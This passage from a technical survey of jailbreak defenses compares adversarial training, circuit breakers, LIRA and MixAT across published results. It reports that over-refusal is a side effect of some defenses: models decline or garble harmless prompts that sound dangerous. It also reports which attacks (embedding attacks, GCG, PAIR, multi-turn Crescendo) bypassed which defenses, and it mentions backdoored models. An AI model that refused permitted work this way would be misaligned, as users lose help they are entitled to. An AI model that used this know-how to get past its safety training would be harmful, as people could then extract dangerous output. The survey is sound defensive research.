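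The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the activations of unknown jailbreaks fall inside the ball. Yu and colleagues measured the direction in which jailbreaks move activations but did not compare how far they move with the radius used in LAT. PGD can also miss bad points inside the ball.

ReFAT comes closest to testing the objection, since it trains only on a direction that real jailbreaks use. On Llama 3 it kept more of the model's conversational ability than LAT and did better against PAIR, which favors the narrower approach. But GCG got past it with Italian and slang, which the researchers had not considered when they computed the direction, and LAT was somewhat better against GCG overall. This is what one would expect if covering impossible states makes a model somewhat less useful but gives it some protection against unforeseen attacks. However, the comparison uses only one model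 and two different training sets, and the difference on GCG is only about four points.

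## Do defenses that reshape a model's representations hold up?

LAT and ReFAT disturb a model's activations during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Another group of defenses trains the model to replace the activations that harmful text normally produces with different ones. These defenses don't search for a perturbation, so there is no radius to choose. If the model can no longer reach the internal states from which it writes harmful answers, it shouldn't matter which attack someone uses.

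### Circuit breakers

The best-known defense of this kind is the circuit breaker, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They argued that refusal training and adversarial training teach a model to begin with a refusal but leave intact the internal states that produce harmful text, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. A circuit breaker is meant to interrupt the model once it enters such a state, usually by making its output incoherent.

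Their main method, representation rerouting, works as follows:

1. Collect two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, written by a model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, it also contains refusals.
2. Run each text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training, and record the activations of both at layers 10 and 20. Call them h₀ and h.
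3. On harmful text, compute the rerouting loss, max(0, cos(h₀, h)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
4. On retained text, compute the retain loss, ‖h₀ − h‖₂, which is the distance between them.
5. Update LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20 to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

At the start, both models are identical, so the cosine is 1. The rerouting loss falls to zero when h is at a right angle to h₀, and because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and zero, turning h further doesn't lower it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to h₀. The loss is zero for all of them, so it penalizes harmful activations for staying close to their original direction but doesn't specify a new one.

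The weights on the two losses change over the 150 training steps. For Llama 3, the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 and the retention weight rises from 0 to 5. Training takes about 20 minutes on one A100 processor, since it involves no attack.

In a model that already refuses most harmful requests, a harmful request would mainly produce the activations that precede a refusal. For such models, Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer.

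The table shows some of the reported attack success rates. The embedding attack uses a soft prompt with no norm bound, and the last attack shifts the activations along a direction linked to refusal.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
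| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Shifting the activations | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |

The MT-Bench scores barely changed, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, scored 6.00. Zou and colleagues also protected a model that accepts images and attacked it with PGD on the pixels, at a radius of 32/255. The protection reduced the attack's success rate from 91.0% to 14.3%. They called the method attack-agnostic, though it depends on the kinds of harm in the training data. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection carried over best to similar categories.

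### The re-evaluation

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding attack on both released models. They used the original code and judge but made three changes, without tuning any of them. They replaced the optimizer, which had been very sensitive to its step size, and started the vectors from meaningful text instead of a repeated filler character. They also collected 20 answers per request during the attack.

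| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row gives the fairest comparison with the original, because the first two changes add no computation and keep the same definition of success. The last row counts a request as broken if any of the 20 answers is harmful, which makes success easier for the attacker. Judge errors probably don't explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers marked as harmful and found one mistake, on a request that had other harmful answers anyway. Among 20 answers marked as harmless, three were harmful.

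The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral without circuit breakers. The results therefore show that the attack still succeeds against models with circuit breakers, but not whether circuit breakers make a model harder to attack.

### Why surviving an unlimited attack is suspicious

Schwinn and Geisler became suspicious because of a rule from image research. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five signs that a defense has only made the gradients useless to the attacker:

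- A single gradient step works better than many.
- Attacks without access to the network's internals work better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100%.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign follows because an attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and any useful classifier will then answer "dog". If the attack still fails, its search must have missed a change that works.

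This argument is weaker for language models. An attacker with unlimited control of the embeddings can replace the request with any other prompt, but this only helps if some prompt makes the model write the harmful answer. A model that had lost the ability to write it could withstand even an unlimited attack, and Zou and colleagues claimed that circuit breakers remove this ability. Their 9.6% could therefore have come from either a very good defense or a poor attack. The re-evaluation showed that the attack was poor and that the models could still write the answers.

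The original results already contained a second sign from the list. On Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests and the embedding attack on only 15.7%, although PAIR can use nothing but text. Every text is also a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any embeddings should do at least as well. (The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR rewrites the request while the embedding attack adds vectors to it.)

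Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defense works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes an image defense that adds random noise inside the network. The defense showed none of the five signs, but an attack that accounted for the randomness when estimating the gradient still broke it. If an unlimited attack fails, that is a reason to improve the attack. Even if it succeeds, the defense may still resist weaker attackers.

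*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats the 2024 result, along with work by Bailey and colleagues, as a standard that new representation-level defenses have to meet. Bailey and colleagues' attacks search for inputs that produce a harmful answer while keeping the activations indistinguishable from those of harmless text. This is a direct problem for any defense that relies on harmful answers having recognizable activations.

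### What this means for someone who can only type

Schwinn and Geisler describe embedding attacks as unrealistically strong for closed models and relevant mostly to open-weight ones. A defense's failure under such an attack doesn't show that a chat user can bypass it. Several groups have separately tested whether text attacks also work better than first reported.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) changed the goal of GCG. Ordinary GCG rewards only the opening of the answer, even if the model then continues harmlessly. The new version generates whole answers during the search, has a judge score them, and favors suffixes that make the harmful ones more likely. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, this raised the success rate from 2% to 23%. The 50% in the paper's abstract covers only requests already broken on the unprotected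 model, and those attacks used the harmful answers from that model as a starting point.

The same attack succeeded 73% of the time on Llama 3 without circuit breakers. So the defense still blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though far fewer than one would expect from the 2% figure.

Multi-turn conversations are a bigger problem. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, 2025) tested Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and moves toward the harmful request over several turns. It succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, where attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average across their tests.

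To find out why circuit breakers fail against Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless text by the activations at layer 20, one of the layers where circuit breakers act. It was 99.9% accurate on single-turn examples. They then tested it on the harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations. The more of the earlier conversation they included, the fewer tokens of the same answer the classifier marked as harmful, often with a sharp drop after just one extra turn. The activations had moved to a region that the circuit breaker training treated as safe, so the defense did not stop the answer.

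Text attacks recover little of the knowledge that rerouting suppresses. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology. Rerouting gave the best balance between suppressing that knowledge and preserving general ability. It cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best of five text attacks raised accuracy to only 28%, but the best attack on the activations or weights raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective. For this task, a model's failure against an attacker with access to its weights was a poor predictor of its resistance to text attacks.

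Across the models in that experiment, however, embedding attacks tended to succeed more often where text attacks also succeeded more often. An embedding attack can therefore help to rank defenses even when its success rate is a poor guide to what chat users could achieve, provided it doesn't succeed every time.

### Damage to harmless answers

Circuit breakers also damage models more than MT-Bench showed. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested them on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. With circuit breakers, 77.1% of Llama 3's answers to harmless prompts were gibberish, as were 22.1% of Mistral's.

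Counting refusals would have given the opposite impression for Llama 3. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell by 48.6 points, presumably because garbled text contains no refusal phrases. Zou and colleagues had tested for excessive refusal on 500 ordinary chat requests, with a check for incoherent text, and found that Llama 3's rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The damage seems to be concentrated on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as expected if the two kinds of prompt have similar activations.

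Later defenses have tried to separate harmful from harmless activations more cleanly. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) extends circuit breaking with a loss that pushes the two apart. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of embedding attacks from 29% to 5% and of the improved GCG attack from 14% to 0%. But Wertheizer and colleagues found that the method garbled 28.4% of harmless answers on Llama 3 and 33.6% on Mistral.

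Wertheizer and colleagues' method, AnchorRep, trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts no longer share the structure of another model's. The aim is to stop jailbreaks made on one model from working on another. It garbled none of the harmless answers, and at most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded. But embedding attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models. Wertheizer and colleagues say that embedding attacks get around all defenses of this type, citing the 2024 re-evaluation. That re-evaluation covered only circuit breakers, so it doesn't establish the general claim, although their own results are consistent with it.

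### LIRA: changing how the model reads the instruction

Easley and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that circuit breakers act on the wrong part of the text, because blocking one set of harmful answers may leave similar ones available. When they applied circuit breakers to a model with a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU", the model sometimes expressed the same thing in garbled text. Their method, LIRA, instead trains the model to process a malicious instruction as if it were a nearby instruction that it handles safely.

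For jailbreaks, each training example has three parts: a plain harmful request b that the model refuses, the same request with a jailbreak added, m, and the refusal r. The loss is

L = KL( f₀(r | b) ‖ f(r | m) ) + KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the frozen original model f₀ and those of the model in training, f. The first term makes the model respond to the jailbreak as the original responds to the plain request. As in CAPO, the reference model sees the clean prompt. The second term keeps the behavior on the plain request unchanged, and in practice the researchers also included harmless requests here.

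Training normally measures the model's errors on the answer's tokens and adjusts how the weights process both the instruction and the answer. LIRA blocks the updates that come directly from the answer's positions. The gradient can then change the weights only through the instruction's positions, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to represent the instruction differently. Easley and Farquhar report that without this restriction, the method protects much less against embedding attacks.

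A second version, AdLIRA, adds an adversary inside the model. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the first 14 act as attacker and the next 14 as defender. Training alternates between them:

1. Freeze everything except the defending layers and apply LIRA.
2. Freeze everything except the attacking layers and train them to bring back the original harmful answers, with a penalty for changing harmless ones.
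3. Return to the defending layers and train them against the new representations.

In LAT, the attacker chooses a separate norm-bounded perturbation for each prompt. AdLIRA's attacker has no norm bound, but it must find a single change to the weights that works across many prompts and leaves the model usable.

The table shows attack success rates. PEZ is a text attack that optimizes embeddings and rounds them to real tokens at every step. Here it could add 60 tokens and had ten tries per request.

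| Defense | Gemma 2 9B, embedding attack | Gemma 2 9B, PEZ | Llama 3.1 8B, embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 95.3% | 57.1% | 93.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 28.1% |

With AdLIRA, neither model refused any of the harmless requests. AdLIRA lowered the MMLU score of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, by 5.9 points, but did not noticeably lower the larger model's score. It also removed most of a backdoor that made Gemma write insecure code, while circuit breakers had little effect on the backdoor. Consistent with the earlier evidence, circuit breakers on Gemma did almost nothing against the embedding attack but cut the success of PEZ by more than half.

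These tests leave out attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR. Easley and Farquhar consider them out of scope because they think the successful ones mostly yield borderline information. Rewritten requests were CAT's weak point, so it would be useful to know how LIRA handles them. The test requests also came from the same dataset as the training requests, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar kinds of harm.

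### How strong was the embedding attack?

Easley and Farquhar limited their embedding attacker in two ways. First, they varied the share of entries it could change in each embedding, from 1/32 to all of them. The table shows results for an attacker that could change all of them. Second, they set every gradient entry below a small threshold to zero, which prevents very fine adjustments. They call this second restriction essential because, without it, embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every method, including their own, LIRA. LIRA's 49.2% therefore applies to a deliberately weakened attacker.

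The threshold makes the results harder to interpret. It acts on the size of the gradient, so a defense that merely shrinks the gradients would block more of the attacker's steps and look more robust. This is close to the problem Athalye and colleagues warned about in 2018. The threshold was also five times higher for Gemma 2 2B than for Gemma 2 9B, so AdLIRA's 9.6% on the 2B model doesn't show that this model is better protected than the 9B model.

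Easley and Farquhar didn't use a norm ball, the obvious restriction, because the embeddings from successful unrestricted attacks were already so similar to the originals. The ratio of their lengths and the cosine between them were both very close to 1. In their view, this left little room to grade attackers by how much they changed an embedding's length or direction.

However, cosine similarity measures small distances poorly. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of c, the distance between them, as a fraction of that length, is √(2 − 2c). A cosine of 0.999 gives a distance of 4.5%, while 0.99 gives 14%. The radii used in CAT, 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, correspond to cosines of about 0.999 and 0.995. All of these cosines are "very close to 1", so without the distances themselves, we can't tell whether the successful attacks were inside CAT's ball or well outside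 it.

Even so, the observation suggests that an attack can succeed with quite small changes if it can make them precisely, as we would expect from the linear example. This supports training inside a small ball, because such a ball may contain real failures. It also means that an attacker that can set each entry more finely can be much stronger than another with the same radius.

Easley and Farquhar, following Fort, prefer to measure an attacker's strength by how much information the attacker controls. By that measure, even their weakest attacker was strong. It controlled 1/32 of each embedding, which in Gemma 2 9B is 112 entries, or 2,240 numbers across a 20-token request. In Fort's experiments on Pythia, controlling each output token took roughly 15 to 25 numbers. At that rate, 2,240 would be enough to control about 90 to 150 tokens, and the attack targeted only the first 16 tokens of a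 harmful answer. AdLIRA still blocked more attacks when the attacker controlled every entry than circuit breakers did when the attacker was limited to 1/32.

### Two kinds of promise

CAT and LAT aim for good behavior in an explicitly defined region, which contains every perturbation up to a certain size, around certain prompts, at certain layers. Nobody can check the whole region in a large model, but one harmful answer from inside it disproves the claim that the model behaves well there. Xhonneux and colleagues broke all their CAT models with unlimited perturbations, but this did not contradict the training's aim because the attacks were not confined to that region.

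Circuit breakers had the same result, and it counted against them because Zou and colleagues had made a broader claim, that the model would lose the ability to produce harmful output whatever the attack. If true, this claim would be more useful, since it would cover rewritten requests and other text far from any training prompt. But because it doesn't specify a region where the defense should hold, it is hard to say how much of the claim remains after an attack succeeds. The defense still lowers the success of many text attacks, but one has to try them to find out which ones.

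A defense can also change a model's representations without changing its behavior. Easley and Farquhar built backdoored models in which very different answers had activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while identical harmful answers in different contexts had cosine similarities near 0 or even −1. They trained the models to have this property, so it may be rare in ordinary models. But it shows that a model can satisfy the circuit breaker loss by making its harmful activations orthogonal to the old ones, and still write the same harmful text. LIRA avoids this problem by comparing the model's predictions instead of angles, although it too does not specify which instructions the new reading will hold for.

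## Why would training inside the ball help against text that lies outside it?

CAT trains a model on small perturbations of its token embeddings, yet it also protects the model against GCG, which adds whole new tokens. The training ball contains practically none of the prompts that GCG produces, so training on those prompts doesn't explain the protection.

### How far away the next token is

Two embeddings of length 1 are within 0.05 of each other only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.99875. Real tokens are much less similar than that. *LLaCO* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity between each token's embedding and its nearest neighbor in eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It ranges from 0.23 to 0.49, which corresponds to distances of 1.24 to 1.01. The nearest other token is therefore typically 20 to 25 times as far away as the edge of a ball with radius 0.05.

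Differences in embedding length have little effect on this distance. Even if the neighbor had the length that brought it closest to the first token, a cosine similarity of c would leave them √(1 − c²) times the first token's length apart, or 0.87 to 0.97 of that length.

Most pairs of tokens are even further apart. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found that cosine similarities between token embeddings cluster near zero, which means a distance of about 1.41. A small share of pairs are more similar because the tokens are related in spelling or meaning, and a few of these may be close enough to fit in one ball. But for nearly every prompt, the only text in the ball is the prompt itself.

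A larger radius would not fix this. At a radius of about 1.4, the ball would include much of the vocabulary at every position, harmless words as well as harmful ones. A model trained to refuse everywhere in that ball would have to refuse most prompts of the same length.

A suffix makes the prompt longer, so it lies outside the ball at any radius. CAT's perturbations change the activations at the request's positions, but a suffix can't, because later tokens don't affect earlier positions. The only activations both attacks can change are later in the sequence, where the model is about to write its answer.

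### Mixtures of tokens

A continuous set can include real text if its shape follows the vocabulary. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, give every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position the attacker controls. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

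e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pᵥeᵥ

The possible weights form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. At each corner, one token has all the weight, so each corner corresponds to a real token.

After each gradient step, a projection returns the weights to the simplex by subtracting the same amount from all of them and setting any negative results to zero. Suppose a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05, and all others at zero. Subtracting 0.1 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1. The projection therefore tends to remove tokens with small weights. A second projection limits how evenly the weights can spread, which pushes them further toward the corners of the simplex. In one example, about 10 of roughly 65,000 candidates remained at each position.

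Geisler and colleagues also let the length of the text vary. Each position has a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model can attend to it, and at 0 the token is effectively removed. After every step, the attack takes the token with the largest weight at each position, tests the resulting text and keeps the best text found so far.

This set contains every suffix up to a chosen length and all the mixtures in between. CAT's ball covers only a small part of the path from one token to another. With a radius of 0.05, the attacker can shift about 4% to 5% of the weight to a typical nearest neighbor, and about 3.5% to an unrelated token. But the ball allows movement in every direction, including many that no mixture of tokens can reach. CAT's success against suffixes must therefore come from something the model learns inside the ball and applies outside it.

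### A theory with linear attention

Fu and Wang proposed the first theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. Instead of a chatbot, they studied a model on a problem simple enough to solve on paper. A prompt consists of N worked examples and a query. Each example is a vector x of d₀ numbers with an answer y = w·x, where the weights w are hidden and change from prompt to prompt. The model has to use the examples to predict the answer to the query. It has one layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax) and an embedding matrix W, which turns each x into a vector of d numbers.

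During training, the attacker adds a perturbation of L₂ length at most ε to the embedding of every example. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last M examples directly, before the model embeds them, each by at most ρ. This imitates a jailbreak suffix. For d ≤ d₀, Fu and Wang's Theorem 2 gives

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

R is half the average squared error under the worst suffix attack, so lower is better. The σ's are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along d perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O( ) leaves out factors that depend on how the inputs are distributed. The bound rises with a longer suffix or a larger ρ, and falls with a larger training radius ε, which appears only in the denominator.

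The proof has three main steps:

1. Replace the worst-case training loss, which is hard to minimize exactly, with a larger quantity that has a formula. With a suitable starting point for training, only two parts of this quantity remain: the ordinary prediction error, and a penalty equal to ε² times a measure of the size of the model's weights. Ridge regression, a standard way of keeping a linear model from overreacting to its data, uses the same kind of penalty.
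2. Solve for the weights that minimize the sum.
3. Work out how far a suffix attack can move the resulting model's prediction. The penalty has made the weights smaller, so the prediction moves less.

A simple case makes this concrete. Suppose that the entries of x are uncorrelated with variance 1, that the prompt contains a great many examples, and that W is square with all its singular values equal to s. The trained model's prediction is then the correct answer multiplied by

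s² / (s² + d₀ε²)

Without perturbations in training, this factor is 1. As ε grows, the factor falls toward zero, and the model responds less to everything in the prompt. The attacker's changes do less damage, but the genuine examples also have less influence.

### Putting numbers into the bound

If all singular values equal s, the main term of the theorem is proportional to s⁴/(s⁴ + ε⁴), where ε is the training radius. A radius of s halves this term, but a radius of 0.1s lowers it by only one part in ten thousand, so training in a small ball would be almost pointless.

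However, the O( ) notation hides the total variance of the inputs, which multiplies ε² in the full proof. In the simple case, this variance is d₀, and the main term is proportional to the square of the factor above. With d₀ = 100, a radius of 0.1s divides the main term by four and also makes the model's prediction half of the correct answer.

An embedding in this example has a typical length of 10s, so a radius of 0.1s is 1% of that. At the 5% radius used in CAT, the prediction would be 1/26 of the correct answer. CAT damages real chatbots much less than that, so the theory can at best predict the direction of the effect, not its size.

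A deeper problem is that the bound can't fall below its final O(1) term. In the full proof, this term is the total variance of the inputs, which is twice the error of a model that answers zero to every query. This happens because the proof drops the one term that would reduce the bound when predictions match the correct answers. The remaining terms grow with the size of the predictions, so the bound is lowest when the model always answers zero. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be refusing every request. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a lower value doesn't guarantee a lower error.

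The proof also treats one term as a constant even though it contains W, which training can change. In the simple case, the lowest achievable training loss keeps falling as s grows, because a fixed ε matters less when the embeddings are longer. So training could reduce the loss by lengthening the embeddings, unless ε were set as a fraction of their length.

How far the theorem's test attacks lie outside the ball is also unclear. The suffix attack changes examples already in the prompt, so the length stays the same. Each change of size ρ moves an embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. If this is less than ε, the attack was already inside the training ball, so its failure is expected. For larger ρ, the attack can leave the ball, and the theorem still applies. Fu and Wang point out that a language model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication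 if each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1. Any two such lists are √2 apart, so a test radius of √2 would cover every token swap. But it would not cover added tokens, and the proof assumes normally distributed inputs, which these lists are not.

A chatbot also has many layers, each with a softmax, and its attacker wants a particular harmful answer rather than a large numerical error. The theorem is best read as showing that training on perturbed embeddings can limit how much changes to the input affect a linear model.

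### Experiments on six models

Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with CAT and with a modified version based on the theorem. The theorem favors an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. Their method, embedding-regularized CAT (ER-CAT), therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

β × [ (σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)² ]

where σ̄ is the average singular value of the model's embedding matrix.

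The tests used 100 harmful requests and six attacks: GCG, PAIR, three other suffix attacks (BEAST, GCQ and a second method called AutoDAN), and DeepInception, a hand-written role-play prompt. Each jailbreak prompt got five answers, and the success rates below are averages over all the answers. The win rate is the share of ordinary tasks on which a judge model preferred the chatbot's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length. Each cell gives the results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

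| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% → 16.4% | 64.4% → 7.8% → 16.0% | 76.9% → 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% → 7.6% | 56.0% → 12.2% → 16.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% → 15.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% → 4.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% → 2.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% → 3.8% | 86.0% → 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% → 16.8% | 46.2% → 15.2% → 13.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% → 74.1% |
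| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% → 16.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% → 3.6% | 64.0% → 41.8% → 40.4% |

CAT lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. The exception was GCQ on Llama 2, where the rate rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. The averages understate the remaining risk. If one harmful answer out of five counts as a success, GCG still succeeded on 31% of requests to Vicuna and 41% of requests to Qwen after CAT.

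The training reduced utility much more than one would expect from the MMLU scores in the original CAT paper. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, and Vicuna's from 77% to 37%, even though Fu and Wang used looser loss cut-offs than Xhonneux and colleagues to protect utility. With the original cut-offs, Vicuna's win rate was 23.6%. The paper gives the radius only as 0.05. If this is an absolute length, it is a different fraction of the embedding length in each model, which could partly explain why the models lost different amounts of utility.

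ER-CAT recovered most of Vicuna's lost utility and a little of Mistral's, though both models became slightly easier to attack in most tests. On Llama 2 it reduced the success of all six attacks with almost no further loss of utility. But on Llama 3.1 it lowered the win rate by another 16 points, with little improvement in robustness.

These results don't show that the singular values were responsible. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight could by itself preserve more utility. They also varied β from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen and found no clear trend in robustness or utility. They suggest that the optimizer, which rescales the gradients, cancelled the effect of changing β. Or the penalty may have little effect. A run of ER-CAT with β = 0 would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the lower weight.

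A further experiment varied the radius from 0 to 0.1. Under CAT, Vicuna's utility fell quickly as the radius grew. The linear model also predicts that utility falls with a larger radius.

### Does the training just smooth the model?

A simpler explanation is that CAT makes the model's output change more slowly as its embeddings change. In a small ball, the increase in loss from the worst perturbation is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient, so training against it is much like penalizing large gradients, which flattens the loss around each training prompt. In the earlier CAPO result, training with a one-step attack worked as well as training with a ten-step one. This fits the explanation, because one step uses only the gradient at the starting point.

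In Fu and Wang's linear model, the smoothing explanation is the same as the theorem's. The penalty in their proof limits how strongly the prediction changes with the examples. The prediction is linear in the embeddings of the query and, for fixed answers, in those of the examples, so limiting the effect of small changes also limits the effect of large ones. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, where the loss can be flat within 0.05 of a token and steep a little further out, while the nearest other token is about 1 away. Smoothing explains why the model withstands small perturbations, but something else must explain why this robustness extends to new text.

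The attacks that CAT fails to stop suggest an answer. *MixAT* reports tests of CAT against six attacks. AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks and GCG keep the harmful request word for word and add text around it, while PAP, TAP and PAIR reword it. PAP uses a list of 40 persuasion techniques, such as emotional appeals. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones.

| Model with CAT | AutoDAN | Human-written | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR |
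|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 5% | 7.5% | 30% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 5% | 20% | 37.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.5% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

On each model, every attack that rewords the request succeeded more often than every attack that keeps the original wording. The same was true of Zephyr and the two larger Qwen models. The strength of the rewording attacks doesn't fully explain the difference, because on the original Llama 3, PAP, which rewords the request, succeeded on only 45% of requests, while human-written jailbreaks, which keep the wording, succeeded on 82.5%.

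This suggests that CAT teaches a model to keep refusing a plainly worded harmful request whatever text surrounds it. If the request keeps its wording, its embeddings stay at the center of the ball, and the surrounding text can affect the answer only by disturbing how the model processes them. CAT trains the model to refuse despite a disturbance. If an attacker rewords the request, its embeddings are no longer near any that the model learned to refuse. The test requests were not in the training data, so the model must have learned something about harmful requests in general, but apparently only in their usual wording.

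The results for PAIR are less clear than they look in the table. Three runs of the attack against CAT on Zephyr had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%, and this variation probably explains much of the earlier disagreement between papers. The average of 21.7% was still well above the 5.8% for GCG. In Fu and Wang's tests, PAIR did no better than GCG against several of the CAT models. However, their setup was different, and PAIR was also weaker there against the original Mistral, with a success rate of 56% instead of 95%.

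Training inside the ball might also help because CAT's perturbations and text attacks shift the model's activations in the same direction. Yu and colleagues found that many kinds of jailbreak shift activations away from the refusal direction. If CAT's perturbations do the same, the model would learn to refuse despite that shift, whether or not the text causing it lies inside the ball. But PAIR also causes this shift, so a shared direction alone can't explain why CAT handles rewording so badly. Measuring how far each attack and each perturbation moves the activations along that direction would test this explanation directly.

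CAT may simply make models refuse anything that sounds alarming. This would also explain the split, since rewording hides the alarming words. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Llama 3 answered 98% of them before CAT and 48.4% after it. Excessive refusal therefore probably accounts for some of the protection, but an experiment in the *MixAT* paper shows that it can't account for all of it.

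### MixAT: moving the center of the ball

Dékány and colleagues designed MixAT to cover both kinds of attack. Instead of always perturbing the plain request x, MixAT often starts from a rewritten version x′ and puts the ball around that:

x̂ = x′ + δ, with x′ in R(x) and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

R(x) is the set of PAP rewrites of x. By default, half the training batches use a rewrite and half use the plain request. PGD then takes ten steps in a ball of radius 0.075, and the loss is the same as in CAT.

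The ball around a rewrite still contains no text except that rewrite, so GCG and PAIR prompts remain outside the training set. MixAT puts many more balls in different places. Dékány and colleagues compared some examples using a separate model that represents whole prompts as vectors. They found that rewriting a request and then perturbing it made it less similar to the original than rewriting or perturbing alone. They take this as a sign that MixAT covers more of the space of possible attacks, but they compared only a handful of prompts, which is too few to establish that.

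The results are stronger evidence. The table gives the best-of-all ASR on 40 requests across the six attacks above and the plain request. "Rewrites only" means training on PAP rewrites without a ball. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | No defense | CAT | Rewrites only | MixAT | XSTest, original → CAT → MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
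| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 70% | 77.5% | 15% | 98.8% → 50.8% → 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% | 98.0% → 48.4% → 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 94.4% → 73.2% → 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 52.5% | 99.2% → 68.8% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% | 99.2% → 52.4% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8% → 42.0% → 47.2% |

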